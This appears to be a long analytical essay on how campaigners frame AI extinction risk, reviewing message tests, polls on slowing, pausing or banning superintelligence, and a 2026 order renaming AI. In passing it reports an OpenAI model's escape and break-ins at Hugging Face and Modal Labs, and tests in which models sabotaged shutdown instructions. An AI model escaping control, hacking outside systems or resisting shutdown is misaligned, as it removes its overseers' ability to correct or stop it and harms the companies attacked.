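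Caleb Biddulph, another forum member, replied that "artificial superintelligence" is fairly self-explanatory and may help make clear that the campaign is not about today's AI. He argued that films such as *The Terminator* have already taught people to connect it with extinction, and that many respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the arguments. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care. rcc agreed that emotion was a good place to start but disagreed about the films, saying that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, which seem very far from the Terminator.

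Viewers of an advertisement need to understand roughly what "superintelligence" means, but they don't need a definition that would satisfy a court. MIRI could check their understanding by asking people leaving the cinema what they thought they had refused. Nobody in the exchange had figures on this.

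## Tests of competing AI warnings, 2025–2026

MIRI's cinema campaign is based on the assumption that people who hear about extinction will want to act. Between October 2025 and August 2026, four groups of researchers gathered evidence on that assumption by giving people warnings about AI and asking how they responded. Two studies ranked many warnings, and extinction came last in both. The other two examined how people come to believe in a catastrophe, and found that some audiences become more convinced.

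All of these tests compared arguments more than names, so campaigners can't use the results to choose between "superintelligence" and "superhuman AI". The results are more useful for deciding which consequence to mention first.

### Which dangers people would act on

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 American adults which warnings would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

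They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each answer ranks five of the six possible pairs, because the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. In the simplest way of scoring, a message that 30 of 100 people pick as best and 20 pick as worst gets +10. The method makes people choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could give everything high marks.

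Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came next, and their three versions had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one badly received message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

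The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, repeats the claim. In the detailed results, however, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff scores are also purely relative. One theme would have ranked first and another last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, would have led people to sign a petition. The study had no control group and did not give respondents a petition to sign. It indicates that most Americans found other reasons for acting more compelling than extinction, but it does not show that extinction fails to motivate them.

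A British trial with 3,467 adults came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the trial and registered its plan in advance. Its article on the results, *the data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), reports that the trial tested 11 arguments about harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental damage ranked first and extinction last. Job losses ranked much lower than environmental damage, although they are the harm people mention most often without prompting.

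The reported scores on the trial's index are 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, and if zero means no effect, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. The score of 14 would not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

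An index like this doesn't show how large the effects were. If the environmental argument had raised willingness to act by half a point on a seven-point scale, extinction would have raised it by 0.07 points and job loss by 0.29. But the scores would be the same if the environmental argument had raised willingness by only a twentieth of a point, and then even the strongest argument would have made little difference. The four scores also don't show whether the gap between job loss and relationships is larger than chance would produce.

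By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Comparing how well the arguments prompted action would require the share who signed after reading each one, not just this overall figure. A survey that presents a petition to people also removes most of the effort of finding one.

Social Change Lab calls environmental impacts "the strongest predictor of willingness to act". This could mean that reading about the environment made people more willing to act, or that people already worried about it were more willing, possibly because they were used to petitions and protests. Only the first would show that the message works. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was, but that doesn't show that anger makes people act. Researchers can't assign anger at random, as they can an argument, and people inclined to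 act may also anger easily.

Warnings about jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one. The tests differed in country, method and the other warnings they included. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, and the British trial did not cover children's attachment to chatbots, one of the subjects that most worried the American study's focus groups. The focus groups also suggest why concern about jobs may not lead to action. Participants cared deeply about their work, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

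The researchers had interests in the results. Two of the American study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risks. The others work for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency. A conclusion that campaigns need better-tested messages suits all three employers. But the authors take extinction seriously and want governments to prevent it, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look unpersuasive.

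Social Change Lab's application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors and says the organisation's founder worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The article about the trial reports that the Climate Emergency Fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article also urges other foundations to fund such work, and the environmental result is convenient for that appeal. Registering the plan in advance made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but did not limit how the organisation could present the results.

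Evidence from outside the trial fits its ranking. In a Gallup poll that the article cites, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. But opponents of a data centre may be objecting to noise, electricity bills or a secret deal with the developer rather than to AI, and some might have opposed a warehouse just as strongly.

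### What makes a catastrophe believable

Engagious, an American research firm, studied how to persuade people who think AI catastrophe is science fiction. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In the first round, participants heard about current problems with AI and then about catastrophic risks, which they were told to worry about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the OpenAI model's escape and its break-in at Hugging Face became public. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.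 Engagious reports that participants no longer saw the risks as implausible scaremongering.

The executives may have failed because people suspect their motives. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can also advertise a product's power. Engagious does not report that conservatives gave this explanation, and conservatives may simply have disliked the three men. The economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues found in an online experiment on AI and energy use that it made little difference whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. That result doesn't rule out Serazio's explanation, because neither messenger had an AI model to sell.

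The comparison between the two rounds is only suggestive. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear about the executives or the incident, and it also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, after which participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary does not include dial readings or the number of participants.

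Engagious also tested a speech in favour of rapid AI development and concluded that its arguments were weak. Participants did not believe the speech's promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. A better test would have let supporters of rapid development write their own speech, since the research was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. Engagious does not name a client, but its recommendations, which include a list of regulations that "we need", read like advice to a campaign.

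The most useful result for campaigners may be one that did not depend on catastrophe at all. In the first round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about future disasters. The measures were:

- government testing of AI systems for risks;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
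- more say for citizens over data centres.

Conservatives were more receptive to these measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China follow similar rules, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

A longer discussion can also raise people's estimates of the danger. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a talk of about 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

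Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that rise is partly a result of the answer options. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers recorded 40–60% as 50% and 60–80% as 70%. The smallest possible rise in the median was therefore 20 points, and a few people changing their answers could be enough to cause it. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

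| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Same estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The 89th person had heard nothing. Newcomers' responses changed the most, which is encouraging for campaigners, but there were only 15 newcomers. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

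This audience was very different from the general public. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement rose from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unpersuaded. The study had no control group, and nobody asked participants what they would do or whether they still felt the same a month later.

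Soares had an interest in the result because he was the speaker, had a book to promote, and runs an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence. Kestin chaired the conversation the study evaluates. They disclose these roles and most of the limitations, but the study would be more convincing if people with no part in the event had run it.

### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. They draw all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how any of the three affects responses to AI.

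*Mortality avoidance* comes from terror management theory, which holds that people respond to reminders of death by protecting their self-esteem, clinging more tightly to their worldview, and playing down or rejecting the message. On this account, people would notice the warning "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but then stop paying attention to it.

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by multiplying. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who sees it double once and expects the same absolute increase each year will predict that it becomes only 11 times as large. If AI helps to build better AI, progress might compound, and a forecast of superintelligence within a few years would seem absurd to someone who expects equal yearly increases.

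The *self-reference effect* is people's tendency to remember and engage with information they can relate to their own lives. Most people have worried about a job or a child, so they can relate to warnings about those more easily than to warnings about a machine takeover, which nobody has lived through.

The two message tests give little support to mortality avoidance as the main explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also kill huge numbers of people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk in the American test. In the paper's own data, the AI stories that drew the most online searches were about suicides, including those of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and 16-year-old Adam Raine. A defender could reply that the theory is about reminders of one's own death, and that parents react differently to a threat to a child. But an hour of talk about everyone's death,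 including their own, did not make the Harvard newcomers more sceptical, and none of the 15 lowered their estimate. They had chosen to attend, though, and people who avoid the subject would have stayed at home.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which confronted viewers with mass death in a nuclear war and which they cite as having mobilised the public. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. This is a good reply, but it suggests that viewers can face the prospect of their own death when the danger has a precedent, which strengthens the third explanation and weakens the first.

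None of the four studies tested whether people understand exponential growth. The Future of Life Institute's poll offers some indirect evidence. Nearly half of its respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, so they can hardly have thought rapid progress impossible, although they may not have considered how it would happen. A tendency to underestimate exponential growth might still explain why a detailed scenario feels unrealistic to the rest. A researcher could test this by first measuring the bias in each participant, then checking whether those with more of it react less to a warning about self-improving AI.

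The Engagious groups fit the third explanation best, though only partly. An actual escape made conservatives take catastrophe more seriously, which suggests that the lack of a precedent had been a serious obstacle. But the victim was a technology company that most participants had no connection with, so the story gave them an example without making the danger personal. Trippenbach and colleagues separately discuss the effect of such examples as the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This heuristic may matter more for extinction messages than self-reference does.

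Vivid writing might partly make up for what readers have not experienced. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the kind of victim in a story about AI risk affected readers' concern only by changing how vivid the story seemed. If that is right, campaigners could improve their warnings about extinction without changing the subject. The American message test suggests that the gain would be modest, because theme mattered more than style and the story about the chatbot therapist failed despite being vivid.

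The barriers also leave out the belief that acting will work, which earlier research on movements had emphasised. Someone who opposes a data centre can attend a planning meeting and vote against the officials who approved it, but someone who fears extinction may not know where to start. Benford's disarmament activists felt less able to act as they dwelt on how severe the threat was, and the same problem could produce extinction's low scores even if everyone accepted the warning. Anger may help for a related reason, since it is easier to be angry at a company with a planning application than at "AI".

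### Belief without priority

Many Americans believed in the danger when extinction messages came last in the MaxDiff test, so the barriers matter less than they would if people refused to believe in it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, the month of the test. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

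Some of the 53% may have been answering a dramatic question casually, but the figure still makes it hard to argue that most people dismiss the idea. An older experiment described in *Paper Summary* also found that media items could raise awareness of existential risk among Americans and the Dutch. Extending mortality avoidance to cover people who accept the danger in a survey and then stop thinking about it would make the theory very difficult to refute, because it would then predict either denial or agreement.

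Evidence conflicts on whether concern was rising or falling before 2026. Some campaigners say the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control nearly halved in two years, from 67% to 36%. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, wrote in November 2025 that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and one that the British government published in 2023.

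Both claims about the trend compare results from different polls. Seismic surveyed five countries in June 2025, so a two-year trend has to combine its results with another survey's. If one survey counts everyone who is "somewhat concerned" and the other counts only people who choose loss of control from a list, concern can seem to collapse when nobody has changed their mind. The stable figure comes from people closer to the data, who had no reason to hide a collapse, since it would have strengthened their case against extinction messages. A reliable trend would need the same question asked in the same countries at both dates.

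Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Soon afterwards, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Broadcasters and newspapers around the world reported the estimate.

Trippenbach and colleagues had pointed to three years of warnings that produced little public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly in May 2023 and barely moved during the Bletchley Park summit. The new wave was much larger, so extinction messages can get the public's attention in the right circumstances. These included several real break-ins by AI models, as the Engagious result would predict, and a messenger who had given up a job instead of promoting a product. Nobody can separate the effect of the message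 from the effect of the events.

Even this much attention did not obviously lead people to mobilise. SmarterArticles describes people reading the news and opening a chatbot within the hour. Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* at the end of November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue was not yet "extremely important" to them. Both pieces give the impressions of writers who want more people to act, and neither compares the number of letters, donations or protesters before and after September. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill announced it five days before Coxon resigned, so it is not evidence of a response either.

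### Whether support would carry over to a ban

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigns lead with nearby harms and use the resulting pressure to obtain laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They start from the low priority that voters give to AI. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over the outcome. Campaigners therefore need a subject that people already care about.

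They use chatbot suicides as their main example. Public pressure over these deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and inspectors against more dangerous systems. As a precedent, they point to the way that air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single political cause, "the environment". They also observe that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news of Adam Raine's suicide in August 2025. (Search data are volatile, as they admit, and looking up regulation is a long way from demanding it.)

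Some of the people easiest to mobilise already connect the different harms. Seismic's survey identified a group, the "World Guardians", who vote and sign petitions more than most people. They worry about climate change, AI in warfare and the future of human relationships, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Another group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI enthusiastically but fear for their own jobs. In focus groups they described that fear as part of a wider loss of control. Members of either group might support a campaign that moves from a present harm to a more distant one. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without reducing concern about present harms.

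The remedies for nearby harms are usually much weaker than a ban. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall once it has won age limits or parental controls, which might satisfy the public without creating any capacity to deal with larger risks. Even their preferred laws would allow a company to build superintelligence if it passed the tests and bought insurance. None of the six measures that appealed to the Engagious groups is a prohibition either. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants good regulation of AI, but MIRI or ControlAI could win several such campaigns without getting the prohibition that matters most to them.

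Some arguments about present harm contradict the case for a ban. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. A reader who accepts this will want to keep unreliable software out of hospitals, but may well conclude that warnings about superintelligence are more of the same exaggeration. People angry about jobs are probably easier to persuade, because the fear that AI will replace workers already assumes that AI is capable.

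Data centres are a special case because a successful protest restricts the supply of computing power, whatever the protesters think about extinction. A national moratorium like the one in Sanders's first bill would slow the development of superintelligence. Local victories do so less reliably. Residents of Zeewolde in the Netherlands helped defeat a huge Meta data centre, and the government then restricted the largest facilities to two sites, but construction could continue there. In Uruguay, Google won approval by making its project smaller and giving up water cooling, which answered the campaigners' complaint about drinking water but would do little to reassure someone worried about how the computers would be used.

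Before its trial, Social Change Lab had described the problem of connecting such campaigns in an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025). It wrote that protests formed around particular wrongs, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a face recognition system had wrongly identified. It concluded that such moments "remain disparate and localized" and had not grown into a movement against larger risks. Data-centre protests have since shown that local AI campaigns can grow very quickly, though mostly into a larger movement against data centres.

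None of these studies measured whether support for action on one AI harm leads to support for a ban on superintelligence. A researcher could randomly assign people to read about chatbot suicides, data centres, job losses or extinction, offer them a way to act on that issue, and ask them about a ban a month later. If people who had first acted on one of the more immediate harms were then more likely than a control group to support the ban, that would be evidence for the strategy of starting with those harms. Comparing them with the extinction group would show how much support campaigners give up by not starting with extinction.

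Average scores may also be the wrong guide for a group that wants a ban. A message that mildly interests 60% of people can score higher than one that persuades only 2%, even if those 2% then spend their evenings writing to legislators. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and they regard its members as psychologically unusual. ControlAI's briefings for British lawmakers start with the risk of extinction and have persuaded many of them. A campaign that works this way needs the support of a few thousand unusual people more than that of the typical respondent, while one that hopes to decide an election needs both.

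## Competing names in 2026: "pace", "off switch", "pro-human" and "Super Intelligence"

Some groups looked for demands that more people could accept than a ban. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to "pace" AI. Pollsters asked voters about an "off switch", and unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorsed a self-described "pro-human" declaration. Opponents of limits also changed the vocabulary. In September, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", nearly the same term campaigners used for what they wanted to ban.

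### "Pace" after "pause"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing AI, and that he thought doing so was impossible. By June 2026 his company had moved some way from that position. It warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight and proposed a worldwide agreement to pause, or at least slow down, work on new frontier models (the most capable ones). The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) mentioned only the pause.

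On 28 July employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it calls for preparations, not an immediate change of speed. Even if the government agreed, somebody would have to start the effort, build the tools and decide to use them before any laboratory delayed training a model.

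The 2023 "pause" letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories, but this modest request drew many. A day after the new letter appeared, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. By 2 August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 and listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories.

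The choice of verb may be only part of the explanation. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. Altman had not signed the 2023 letter, which called for a pause, but OpenAI had already paused briefly on its own by the time he adopted the word "pace".

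In the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline, each side does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. This explains why employees of rival companies took their request to a government. The word "pace" also fits, because it implies control over the speed of the whole field, which a company doesn't get by pausing alone.

"Pace" leaves open how fast AI should develop, and even whether it should speed up or slow down, so someone who expects that a slowdown will never be necessary can sign alongside someone who wants one immediately. Journalists soon wrote "slowdown" instead. Nolan's headline described an "AI slowdown plan" and the one in Axios a "safety slowdown", so the public mostly read about a slowdown, which the drafters had deliberately avoided requesting.

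Amodei explained what he meant by "pace" in more detail in an essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new federal department was ready. Both plans would "pace" AI in the ordinary sense of the word, so a legislator could not use a poll showing majority support for pacing to choose between them.

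### "Off switch"

The "off switch" is a more concrete remedy, and people already know it from everyday devices. "Kill switch", which both conservative and liberal groups supported in the Engagious research, is a more dramatic name for the same thing.

The largest figure for the milder version comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Support was almost as high among 2024 Trump voters (84%) as among Kamala Harris voters (89%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

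The question did not specify how the switch would work. The AI Policy Institute explains that researchers distinguish three places to put one:

- *upstream*, where a government controls access to the specialised chips that developers need to train and run the systems;
- *midstream*, where a developer withdraws customers' access to a model or restricts what it can do;
- *downstream*, where somebody cuts the power, the network connection or physical access to a data centre.

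These would lead to very different laws. A midstream rule might change little for a developer that runs a model on its own servers, since the developer can already withdraw access to it. An upstream rule could mean licences for AI chips worldwide.

"Guaranteed" may be the hardest requirement in the question to meet. The institute cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down, and notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If no developer can yet guarantee a working switch, a strict law requiring one would keep the most powerful systems off the market until somebody could, which would be close to a ban in practice. If inspectors accepted a power cut as enough, a law with the same wording would require almost nothing. Few of the 86% are likely to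 have had either law in mind.

### "Pro-human" and "reckless AI"

"Pace" and "off switch" both refer to remedies. "Pro-human" identifies a side, as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" do in arguments about abortion, while the other names refer to an object, a remedy or a consequence. "Pro-human" also implies that anyone on the other side is against humans.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, describes itself as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its website displays the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and several parents' groups. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed it. Teachers, actors and parents presumably worry about different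 things, and because "pro-human" doesn't specify a worry, each group can apply the name to its own.

The declaration therefore resembles the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommended, in which separate complaints merge into one cause. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, endorsed the declaration. The broad name "pro-human" also commits supporters to less. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration but wanted something milder than the Sanders–Casar bill. A Roll Call photograph shows Sanders speaking in Washington on 15 September at a conference on AI legislation called the Pro-Human Assembly, eight days before he and Casar unveiled the text of their ban. People could applaud him there without supporting the bill.

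Others can also easily adopt the name "pro-human". A company that uses AI to look for new medicines can reasonably describe its work that way, and campaigners could not point to anything in the phrase that rules this out.

"Reckless AI" is harder for a company to adopt. The phrase is a criticism of how somebody builds or uses the technology, so a person who relies on a chatbot at work can oppose reckless AI without feeling like a hypocrite. Because recklessness is ordinarily a fault in people, the adjective also hints at blame, which the four main campaign names leave out. The drawback is that hardly anyone supports recklessness, so every company can condemn it and deny that its own products are reckless. A law would need a standard of care for judging those products, and campaigners who agree on the adjective may disagree about that standard.

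### When a poll offers several remedies

The AI Policy Institute's survey is most useful where it made voters choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. The *standards* option would require companies to put safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The *ban* would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The *no regulation* option would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

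| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In the poll, 63% of likely voters chose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when they could choose standards. A campaign and its opponents could therefore truthfully report different levels of support. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it when standards were available. They make up at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban in the first question, which supports the institute's description of the ban's support as more a refusal of the unregulated alternative than a call for prohibition.

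The survey repeated the exercise with local data centres. When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no special AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre. That 19-point drop is far larger than sampling error would explain, as the margin for the whole sample was 4.2 points. The drop complicates the hope that opposition to data centres will turn into opposition to powerful AI, because about a third of the support for a ban disappeared once the developer offered conditions.

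The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ban, because the standards option included guardrails that would prevent AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. A voter who believes those guardrails would work has little reason to want a ban as well. People who want to prohibit superintelligence mostly believe that nobody knows how to build such guardrails, so a pollster would have to offer standards that might fail to test their position.

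In the same survey, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is close to the demand in the superintelligence statement of October 2025, and it had almost four times as much support as the temporary ban did when the alternative was standards. The two questions differ in at least three ways. The 82% question was about AI smarter than humans rather than anything more powerful than today's, it did not use the word "ban", and it asked people to agree or disagree without offering a competing policy. That format tends to produce high figures because some people agree with whatever a pollster reads to them, and the off-switch result has the same weakness. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the 61-point gap is due to the word "ban".

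*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing AI down separately from support for bans, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Three statements covered slowing AI down through public campaigns and government regulation. Three others covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentience in machines. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

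Average support was almost the same, 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for banning, with 4 as the midpoint. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so differences in support for a slowdown account for about two-fifths of the variation in support for bans. Most people who favoured one also leaned towards the other, but many did not. Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans, while politics made no difference to support for slowing down. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of a slowdown, but trust had no significant effect on support for bans once the researchers controlled for how risky people thought AI was.

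Bullock and colleagues found bans about as popular as slower development, while the AI Policy Institute found standards three times as popular as a ban. The surveys are three years apart and used different kinds of questions. Bullock and colleagues had people rate each policy separately, so a person could give both a slowdown and a ban 5 out of 7. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between policies. Congress usually has to pick one bill, so the forced choice is closer to the decision that campaigners want to influence. Separate ratings are better for finding people who would not object if Congress picked the ban.

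Legislators can learn even less about remedies from general unease about AI. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), published in November, compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in each. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, concerned voters outnumbered excited ones by 56% to 18%, but only 21% preferred a ban to standards. An off switch is part of a machine that somebody has built, so a voter can want one because they expect companies to build very powerful AI and see no way to stop them. A politician who promises an off switch can vote against a ban without breaking the promise.

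### The order on "Super Intelligence"

Trump spent some days looking for another name for AI before he settled on one. He asked his Truth Social followers to vote on replacements, and "superior intelligence" won at least once (Walker, 2026, *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", and that US documents would say "super" from then on. Afterwards he asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

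Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. It tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It does not change existing rules, contracts or grants. The order's stated reason is that the technology's abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, as quoted in Schwartz (2026), *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. According to an accompanying fact sheet, the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

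The old name, "artificial intelligence", was also chosen for positioning. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, recounts that the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop to set his interest in reasoning and logic apart from cybernetics, an established field that studied control and communication in animals and machines. Unlike the new name, in Tewari's view, "artificial intelligence" has had seventy years to become established, and the field now has its own journals, conferences and professional societies.

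Reporters attributed the new label to a political motive that the order does not mention. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort to change how the public sees AI, when leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that a public backlash would hold the technology back. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories".

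Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. Some executives who appeared with Trump kept saying "AI". Elon Musk caught himself and switched to "SI", and Huang, after one slip, promised, "I am going to get good at this." No company would comment on the record. Some representatives told Lawler privately that they planned to use the new term with the president and the federal government, and others did not expect it to catch on anywhere else.

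In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence", 9% preferred "super intelligence" and 38% chose neither. The new name was only days old, and people usually prefer the word they know. The poll measured which name people like, but a name they dislike can still change what they think of the technology. Only a wording experiment could show whether "super intelligence" makes it seem less threatening.

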